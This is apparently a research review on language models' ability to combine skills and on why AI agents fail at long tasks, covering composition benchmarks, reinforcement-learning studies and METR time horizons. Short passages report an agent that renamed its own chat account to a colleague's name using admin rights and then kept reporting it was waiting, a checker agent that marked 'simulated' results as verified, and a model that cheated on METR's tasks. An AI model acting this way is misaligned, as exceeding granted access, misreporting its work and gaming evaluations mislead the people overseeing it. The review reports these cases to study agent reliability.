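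A joined question contains numbers that are useless for the common-sense step, and they may distract the model. When Alazraki and colleagues added these numbers to the common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on them fell from 81.1% to 62.8%. Multiplying the lower score by the model's 83.9% accuracy on the arithmetic gives an expected joined accuracy of about 53%, down from 68%. Its actual joined accuracy was 33%, so distraction could account for a little under half of the original 35-point gap. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same adjustment lowers the expected accuracy by only two points and leaves a gap of about 15 points.

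Another possible explanation is that the joined questions are rare in the training data. A statistical test of how closely a text resembles a model's training data rated the joined questions as less similar than either part. This fits the experiments on smaller networks, which did poorly on rare combinations.

The researchers' finding that joined questions mostly activate the neurons for math is harder to interpret. The joined question and its arithmetic version have the same answer and nearly the same wording, so they would probably activate overlapping neurons even in a model that combined the steps correctly.

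Changing the prompt made little difference. The average gap on AgentCoMa was 27 percentage points with self-ask prompting, compared with 29 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Reversing the order of the steps didn't remove the gap either. On 30 questions with the math step first, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.7% and 70.0% on the separate steps but 36.7% on the combined questions, below the roughly 54% expected if errors on the two steps were independent.

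### Finding the step that breaks

Each AgentCoMa problem has only two steps, so the researchers could test each step directly. For longer problems, An and colleagues' method, STaD, reveals the intermediate results one at a time to measure how much help a model needs before it succeeds. They tested six models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters on school math, harder math, and calculations with dates and times. A larger model split each problem into steps and worked out the intermediate results.

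Models with similar scores needed different help. Llama 3.2 3B solved 19.2% of the date and time problems unaided, and IBM's Granite 3.3 2B solved 18.2%. The Llama model tended to get stuck on single skills, such as reading a date written in ordinary language. The Granite model more often got stuck when it had to combine several skills, such as converting units and then adding durations.

An and colleagues argue that many failures come from interactions between skills. In one of their examples, a scheduling task, a model has to find when people's free time overlaps and then count the meeting slots that fit. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time when given only the overlap and 44% when also given the slot count.

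A simpler explanation for this example may be that the models are weak at the individual steps. When the skills were tested separately, the six models got only 11% to 22% of the overlap steps and 15% to 29% of the slot-counting steps right. A model that weak at a step would need the step's answer supplied in any problem. STaD can therefore locate the step where a solution fails, but showing that the combination caused the failure also requires a good score on that step alone.

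### Seeing and reasoning

Models that take images as well as text also have to combine visual and verbal skills. Developers often build them by attaching an image-processing network to a finished language model, so the two kinds of skill come from separate stages of training. Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, tested how well such models combine them. In one task, the model has to answer a written math or knowledge question shown as an image.

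Researchers compared giving a model a single request with giving it two, one to transcribe the picture and another to answer the transcribed question. The gap between the two scores measures how much a model gains when someone else arranges the steps. It ranged from 22.2 points for LLaVA 1.6 Vicuna 13B to 0.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On adding up playing cards under certain rules, Llama 3.2 11B scored 11.3% with one request and 44.2% with two. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored above 99% both ways.

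Qwen2.5-VL-72B counted objects in photographs less accurately than its separate skills would predict. It located the objects correctly 70.8% of the time and counted items in a written list almost perfectly, so it would score about 71% if combining the two steps caused no extra errors. It scored 65.2% when it had to count directly from the photo.

Molmo-7B, by contrast, far exceeded its baseline of about 18%. It was poor at the two separate skills but counted correctly in 56.6% of photos when asked directly. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it directly on counting. If so, it had learned counting as a single skill, and its scores on the two separate skills no longer predicted how well it would count.

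### Have reasoning models closed the gap?

Most of the models above are old or small. There is good evidence that the gap is smaller, though still present, in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a question at length before answering. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. For the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it was 41% for V3 and 31% for the reasoning model R1. Reasoning may not explain all of the difference between the OpenAI models, since o4-mini may differ from GPT-4o in other ways too.

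On AgentCoMa, reasoning training made no clear difference among the open models. SimpleRL 32B, trained with rewards for correct answers, got both parts right on 93.9% of questions and the joined version right on 66.7%. Alazraki and colleagues also ran a few closed models:

| Model | Common sense | Arithmetic | Independence baseline | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 76% | 55% | 68% |
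| GPT-4.5 | 84% | 84% | 71% | 68% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 84% | 67% | 60% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 88% | 88% | 77% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 94% | 86% | 71% |

The OpenAI models were tested on an early set of only 60 questions, where a score can easily be off by 10 points, so these results cannot show whether those models had a gap. GPT-4o's joined score was above its baseline. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a clear gap of about 15 points.

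Some of the tests are now too easy to be informative. Open models score close to 100% on MultiArith whether or not the steps are joined. GPT-4o had almost no gap on Compositional GSM two years ago, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets near-perfect scores on the card games. Scores on Bamboogle are far from perfect, but the gap there is also near zero. The open models get questions wrong on it because they lack the facts.

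Leading models from 2025 or earlier still had room for improvement when researchers last tested them on AgentCoMa and on two-step recall without written reasoning. The public leaderboard that Alazraki and colleagues maintain has 16 entries, all for open models and reported in August 2025. These results don't show whether the frontier models of 2026 still lose accuracy on mixed questions. The trend is toward smaller gaps, and GPT-5.5 fits it by scoring far above the baseline on chained software workflows, although those workflows tested a different kind of joining.

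## Can a model learn to combine skills?

Most of the tests so far measure finished models. In other experiments, researchers train a model on a few skills, choose which combinations it practises, and then test it on the other combinations.

### Skills that fail side by side

*When Skills Fail to Compose* reports the clearest failure, using the digit skills from the earlier example of interference. Each skill is a small learned block in the prompt. The model nearly always failed when it had to apply two skills in one call, but usually succeeded when it applied them in separate calls.

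With two calls, each skill runs without the other block nearby, the model writes out the intermediate string, and the process takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. Because these changes happen together, the researchers separately tested what happens when something comes between a skill and its input.

An empty gap of 20 positions between a skill and its digits was enough to suppress 63 of 66 skills. Retraining with filler in that gap made the skills much more robust to filler, but they still failed when placed next to each other. On the smallest model, every retrained skill scored 100% alone, while the median pair scored 0.3%.

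Skills did work together when they were trained together. After the researchers retrained each digit skill alongside other learned blocks, the median pair scored 98.0% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 95.3% on one with 1.5 billion. They then replaced the block each skill had trained with by another that performs the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but the median pair fell to 12.7% on the smaller model and 0.5% on the larger one. The skills had adapted mostly to the particular blocks they trained with, and much less to the operations those blocks perform.

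Repairing a failed pair of skills can also damage the individual skills. Eight examples of the combination raised a pair's accuracy somewhat, but the skill the researchers had edited then scored a median of only 0.9% to 23.0% on its own task. Mixing in eight examples of the original task kept that score between 88.9% and 99.0%.

Most AI agents keep their skills as text or code, and text did better than learned blocks in some cases. The researchers wrote record-editing skills as documents, each with a procedure and two worked examples. On a 7-billion-parameter model, 16 of the 18 pairs of skills that edit different fields of a record worked about as well in one call as in two when written as documents, while the learned blocks interfered on all 18. The documents still interfered on all six pairs in which both skills change the record's total and the order matters.

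The models had no chance to reason in writing before answering, so these results are weak evidence of how a large model performs when it works through a problem step by step.

### Practising on pairs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report the clearest success. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes any character that repeats the one before it, so "tihess" becomes "tihes," and func_15 puts brackets around every character. To compute func_15(func_16("tihess")), the model has to remove the repeated s first and then bracket each of the five remaining letters. In the reverse order, the brackets would separate the two s's, so func_16 would remove nothing.

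The training had two stages. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B received the code of one function at a time and predicted its output. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on what was left, so that it had to learn what each function's name meant. In the second stage, the model received only names.

Most of the second-stage training used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, earning a reward only for a correct final answer, and training made the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. The researchers also tried a form of imitation, in which the model trained on its own correct solutions. In both cases, the second stage used combinations of functions from one group, and the test used combinations from the other. The test functions were familiar from the first stage, but the model had never practised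 combining them.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on combinations. Imitation learning on pairs of functions also failed to teach the model to combine them, even though it trained on combinations. Reinforcement learning on pairs helped even with longer combinations, raising accuracy on four functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two.

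These scores are still well below the independence baseline. With 90% accuracy on each function, that baseline is 81% for two functions, 73% for three and 66% for four, so the composition gap is about 17 points for two functions and roughly 50 for four. Some of the gap may come from harder inputs, because the first stage used strings of 3 to 10 characters and several functions make strings much longer. Adding brackets, for example, triples the length.

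The models' errors also changed after reinforcement learning on pairs. Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the answers to three-function problems. In models without this training, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the combination, for example by working out only one function. In models with it, that error disappeared, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

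Evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can build new strategies out of simpler skills, although critics argue that it only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If the critics are right, the untrained model should catch up when it gets many tries. It did on problems with one or two functions. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries, counting a problem as solved if any try was right. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also conclude that reinforcement learning can build new strategies in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which uses an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly what the model had learned beforehand.

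### Why single skills are not enough

Training on separate skills failed to teach models to combine them in other experiments too. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of math problems, reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded a model for combining skills.

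He and colleagues trained one version of a model on single edits to data structures such as lists and another on sequences of edits, using the same number of training steps for each. Training on sequences made the model much better at sequences and about as accurate on single edits as training on single edits did. Training on single edits gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. The comparison somewhat favors training on sequences, since each sequence contains several edits to learn from.

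He and colleagues' explanation has two parts. Errors compound, so a skill that is good enough for one step may not be good enough for ten. Also, practising single edits always means starting from a clean list, whereas in a sequence each edit starts from whatever the previous one left. Robots run into the same problem at handoffs between skills.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found a similar limit on string functions modeled on those of Yuan and colleagues. When they left a skill out of reinforcement learning, extra practice on that skill alone did not make up for the omission, but practice on combinations that used it did. They got the best results by first showing the model worked examples of combinations that covered every skill, then using reinforcement learning on combinations not in those examples.

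### Getting the first successes

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues'. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic in a small number system whose digits have scrambled names. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, in which each problem after the first needs the previous answer. Accuracy on these chains rose substantially if the earlier supervised training had included two-problem chains, but didn't rise at all if it had included only separate problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning can strengthen the ability to combine skills but cannot create it.

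The difference may come down to how often the model succeeds by chance at the start. According to a formula from Kong and colleagues, reinforcement learning strengthens a useful step in proportion to p(1 − p)Δ. Here p is the share of the model's attempts that contain the step, and Δ is how much more often those attempts succeed than attempts without it. If the step appears in a fifth of attempts and raises success by 50 percentage points, the product is 0.08. If it appears in one attempt in a thousand, with the same increase in success, the product is about 0.0005, or 160 times smaller. A step that never appears can't be reinforced.

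Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, some of which their model could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three problems, where a model with no experience of chains may almost never have earned a reward. Training the arithmetic model with reinforcement learning on two-problem chains first would settle this, but neither group tried it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning was very good at teaching a model *when* to use a skill. Some of their arithmetic problems were easier to solve by working forward from the start, and others by working backward from the result. A model that had learned both methods but chose between them at random solved 47.0% of long problems. After reinforcement learning it solved 95.7%, mostly because it now picked the right method. A model that had learned only the forward method improved from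 57.0% to 58.3% after reinforcement learning.

A model that rarely succeeds at combining skills can supply some of its own practice material. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small transformers solve the parts of a problem, joined the answers with a fixed rule, and trained the transformers on the joined answers. For example, 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 together give 1133 + 2244 = 3377. In this way, a transformer that began with numbers of 3 to 7 digits learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits. Training it on its own direct answers to the longer sums brought little or no improvement.

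The method breaks down in three ways, which Shin and colleagues tested one at a time:

- Weak parts produce bad lessons. In a task about finding routes through connected rooms, a network that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended at 80.9% on layouts of 2 to 13 rooms. One that began with 79.9% ended at 19.4%.
- The joining rule can be wrong. Joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the correct sum is 3405. Filtering out such cases restored the gains, and the network still learned to carry digits across the join.
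- Some answers never appear in the lessons. When the task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol, no lesson contained a run that was longer than the runs in the two halves. Accuracy on runs that crossed the join fell to almost zero once they were three symbols longer than any run in either half.

Shin and colleagues also tried this training as a short warm-up for reinforcement learning. The warm-up helped most on tasks where the model rarely succeeded without it, as the formula from Kong and colleagues would predict.

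### Showing the skills in the prompt

A model can also pick up a skill from a few examples in its prompt, with no training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model can combine skills learned this way. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a number sign means "swap the two words." The prompt has examples of each symbol alone and a few with both. With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor."

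More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the separate skills usually made performance on the combined task worse. When the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30, Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5%. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They relied mostly on the symbols to decide which examples to follow, so they tended to treat a problem containing an asterisk as a problem about opposites.

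Writing out the intermediate result did not reliably fix this. Given "Grow Respect" with both symbols, a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" and then only needed to swap the words. It swapped them but also took their opposites again, which gave "Respect Grow."

Liu and colleagues then labeled every example with the steps it belonged to. An example of swapping became "Step1: ???, Step2: Sad Less #, Step3: Less Sad," which shows that swapping is what happens between the second and third entries. Averaging their results for 12 models, with 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination, gives:

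| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy on combined tasks |
|---|---|
| Plain | 63.6% |
| Combined examples show the intermediate result | 66.7% |
| All examples carry step labels | 73.4% |

Step labels gave the best score for 10 of the 12 models. Llama 3.3 70B did about equally well with labels (91.3%) and with intermediate results alone (92.2%), so a stronger model may need less help matching skills to steps. The researchers did not test the leading models of the time.

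The same problem helps explain why two calls worked so well for the digit skills. The researchers decided which skill ran in each call, so the model didn't have to choose as well as calculate, as it did with Liu and colleagues' prompts.

### Training coding skills together

Fixing a bug in a large program takes several skills, such as finding the faulty code, changing it and writing a test for the change. In *SWE-Swiss*, He, Yang and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter model on all three skills together, using worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning on the repair skill with test results as feedback. The model reached a leading score for its time, which shows that the recipe works. But we can't tell from the score alone whether training the skills together taught the model to combine them or just made it better at each one.

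*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) tests more directly whether practicing component skills helps with whole tasks. Its training tasks are artificial exercises, such as locating a function or finding which parts of a program depend on each other. Agents trained on these exercises did better on real tasks that were not in their training. Their scores rose by 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by 7.9 points on SWT-Bench Verified, and by 5.1 points on Commit-0 Lite.

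This is consistent with the experiments in which training on single skills failed, because better parts raise the independence baseline even if the model gets no better at combining them. Suppose an agent finds the right function half the time and correctly fixes 90% of those it finds. It succeeds on 45% of problems. If practice raises the first rate to 80%, it succeeds on 72%, with no change in how it joins the steps. Training on a part should therefore help most when that part is weak and the model can already join it to the others. The string functions were the opposite case, since the model had nearly mastered them but had not learned to combine them.

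### Is combining a general skill?

If combining is a skill of its own, a model that learns to combine some skills should be able to combine others. Yuan and colleagues found support for this when they tested a model on functions it had never practised combining. They found further support when they tested whether practice on strings helps with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14.

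A model that had learned only the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. It solved about 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and 35% after reinforcement learning on a mix of single functions and pairs. None of the models had reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. On puzzles with four numbers, the best model solved only about 6%.

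Tests on new combinations of skills provide contrary evidence. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, digit skills trained in combination with some operations scored a median of 0% with operations left out of that training. Repaired skills did little better with new combinations. In one set, the researchers repaired the second skill in each pair by training it with several first skills. It then scored 90.4% with those first skills and 10.4% with one left out of the repair training, compared with 5.7% before any repair.

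Shin and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained a model to write chains of text-processing commands, such as one that takes the first five lines of a file and then sorts them. The model knew every command individually, but it improved less on chains that included commands it had not practised combining.

The results probably differ because the skills take different forms. Yuan and colleagues' functions all take in a string and return a string, so the model can learn one procedure that works for any of them. It applies the innermost function, writes down the result, and applies the next function to that. The learned digit blocks have no such common form. Each one acts on the model's internal state, and a block that works well next to one block may be useless next to another.

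On this reading, models can learn a general procedure for combining skills, but only for skills that produce results the procedure can use. The procedure also doesn't solve other difficulties, such as recognizing which skill a question requires. Even models with extensive reasoning training lost accuracy on AgentCoMa, where nothing in the combined question indicates that it requires common sense before arithmetic.

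## Why do AI agents fail at long computer tasks?

The problems in the experiments above take a handful of steps, but an AI agent may take hundreds. An agent is a language model working in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, sees the result, and repeats until it decides the job is done. A long job gives it many chances to fail, but also many chances to notice and fix mistakes.

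*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study of failed runs, describes an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner." It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent could rename accounts and send messages, but it did not use these skills in a way that completed the task.

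### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes N steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. The independence baseline multiplies the probabilities for all the steps, which gives a success rate of p^N.

With p = 0.99, the chance of success falls just below 50% at 69 steps, to 37% at 100, and to less than 1% at 500. Raising p to 0.999 cuts the error rate tenfold, and the chance of success then stays above 50% until 693 steps, so the agent can handle tasks about ten times as long.

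The formula treats every error as fatal, but many errors are not. An agent that mistypes a command usually gets an error message and can try again.

### Recovering from errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds the possibility of recovery, using a simple model with three states. An agent is clean if its work contains no errors, contaminated if its work contains an error but the task can still succeed, and failed if the damage is permanent. At each step, a clean agent becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated agent recovers with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

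The paper sets q at 3% and b at 5%. The table extends its example by also varying the chance of a slip.

| Chance of a slip per step | Chance of recovery per step | Not failed after 100 steps | Free of errors after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 31% | 22% |
| 3% | 5% | 31% | 23% |
| 3% | 25% | 64% | 58% |

Giving the agent a 5% chance per step of fixing its errors helps about as much as halving the number of errors. With a 25% chance, an agent that has made an error is five times as likely to recover as to fail for good, so only one error in six ends the task. An agent that never recovers would have to make about a fifth as many errors to survive as often.

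These percentages are hypothetical. If most errors did immediate, permanent damage, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, preventing errors would matter more than recovering from them.

The study's evidence on real agents comes from 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. Anthropic's AI model Claude read each run and recorded where the first fatal error occurred and what happened next. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. One agent assigned to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

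An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so they got stuck again in a slightly different way. Restarting from a saved copy of the agent's state would have fixed the error in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restart would have repeated it.

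The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents fix their mistakes and succeed. No one checked Claude's labels directly, but in 59% of the runs that already had a human label, the error Claude chose was within one step of it. Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' skills. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, a content filter blocked the model coordinating the others, and in nearly all of these the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

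Errors may also make later errors more likely. The paper cites an older result in which GPT-4 eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its code edits, but at only 57.2% after a failed edit. This may be partly because failed edits are more common on hard problems. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave models the plan and the facts they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models became less accurate on later steps.

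### Measuring length in human time

Most real tasks have no fixed number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

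A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon has better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and worse on others. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

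METR also excludes jobs that are long only because they contain many separate parts. It would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### A constant chance of failure?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent may have the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, however long the task is. This chance, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, as radioactive material decays, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task would then square the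 success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This is p^N with minutes in place of steps, and Ord tested it by comparing time horizons. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task should complete three in a row about 51% of the time (0.8³), so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model METR had tested, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough given the noise in the data, and took it as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

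People did not fit the pattern as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the difference might come from pooling people of different abilities.

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to rise or fall. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2 to the power −(t/T)^k. The hazard rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. The value of k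 was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

The difference is large for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon. With a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives these success rates:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
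| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

As models improved over the years, the agents' hazard rate fell at every length, but k, which describes the shape of the curve, barely changed.

The task lengths that agents can complete with high reliability are harder to estimate. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds if the hazard rate is constant, and about 3 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right at 99% reliability, although much useful work requires it.

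### Why the hazard can appear to fall

METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths and does not follow an agent through a single task. The falling hazard in Hamilton's result may therefore come from the mix of tasks, rather than from agents becoming more reliable as they work.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of them. The other half are hard, and its chance is 10%. The agent succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks. It succeeds at 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, or 41% of all two-hour tasks. Its chance of failing therefore appears to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, even though the hourly chance stays constant within each kind of task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. GPT-5 always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others, which suggests that METR's tasks do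 differ this much in difficulty.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose close to steadily outside that range. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The hazard rate would also look low wherever extra human minutes add little difficulty.

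### Do agents get worse as they go?

Two other studies from 2026 report the opposite pattern, with reliability falling faster than independent errors would predict.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model tried each task three times with each of two control programs, for a total of 23,392 runs. These are the success rates with the simpler control program:

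| Estimated human time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% |

Khanal and colleagues compared these rates with p^N by treating a task in the 30-to-120-minute group as four short tasks in a row. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the actual rate was 22%. They concluded that an agent that has made one mistake tends to make more.

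The same calculation gives a weaker result across all ten models, because only two fell below the prediction. Qwen3 30B was clearly below it, while GLM-4.5 Air scored 79% against a predicted 81%, well within the margin of error. The other eight did better than predicted, and Mistral 24B scored 63% against a prediction of 30%. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, treated as two short tasks, six of the ten fell below the prediction. On average, success therefore dropped quickly at first and then leveled off as tasks got longer.

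The factor of four is also only an assumption. Measured in human time, the longest tasks are at least 24 times as long as the shortest. At 24 times the length, a constant hazard rate would give DeepSeek V3 a success rate of 0.929 to the 24th power, or about 17%, but the model succeeded 80% of the time. These results therefore look like a falling hazard rate on METR's scale.

GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish the first part of a task in 1% of short runs and 25% of the longest ones. This is Khanal and colleagues' best evidence for linked errors, but the first part of a long task may be harder than the first part of a short one.

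Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, avoided this problem with artificial tasks that could be lengthened without making any single step harder. In one task, the agent looks up an item, which reveals the next item to look up, until it reaches the end of a hidden chain. Seven of nine models had a perfect score on chains of two steps. Three of them show what happened as the chains grew:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
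|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

Qwen2.5 72B scored 87% on eight steps but only 13% on 16. If its chance of failing at each step had stayed constant, it would have scored about 76% on 16 steps, so that chance must have risen.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third of the run to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal describes this as a rising hazard rate, but accuracy can also fall when the hazard rate is constant. An agent that has a 10% chance of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers is right at the first step 90% of the time and at the tenth step 35% of the time. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after their first error, so some or all of the drop may have come from earlier mistakes carried forward. A constant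 chance of failure per step fitted the overall success rates best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

### Why the findings can differ

The studies measure task length in different units. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks that take a person about as long need 15 to 25. On a scale that gives partial credit, scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

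This difference alone could make a hazard rate that is constant per step fall when measured per human hour. Suppose a one-hour task takes an agent 20 steps and a four-hour task takes it 40, because the agent does much of the extra human work in single large steps. If the agent is equally likely to fail at every step and completes half of the one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of the four-hour tasks. Someone who counted only human hours would expect 6% and conclude that the agent was more reliable on longer tasks.

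The mix of tasks also matters. METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty, so the long tasks an agent solves tend to be those that suit it. Mittal lengthened a single kind of task, so an agent that did badly at its steps had no easier long tasks to make up for it.

Tasks also differ in how long an error lasts. In Mittal's tasks, one wrong account balance or string edit usually makes everything after it wrong. A coding agent can run the code, see that it fails and try something else. The three-state model covers both cases by setting the chance of recovery near zero in the first and much higher in the second.

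The choice of models also limits the comparison. Mittal's tests included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and Khanal and colleagues tested only open models. Neither study shows whether the leading agents of late 2026 become less reliable as they work.

Two obvious remedies did not help the models in these studies. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad to record what they had learned. On the two longest groups of tasks, it didn't clearly help any model, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score from 0.85 to 0.71. Mittal shortened the record of earlier steps that models read, and their success fell faster as tasks got longer than it did with the full record. Mittal takes this as evidence that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text. But shortening the record also removed some of the model's own earlier work, so the test doesn't show that long records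 are harmless.

### METR's latest figures

Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The figure for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. But the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

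The margin is wide because few tasks are that long. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Human times for the long tasks are also often guesses, since METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

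Cheating makes the figures even less certain. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on METR's tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those runs as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

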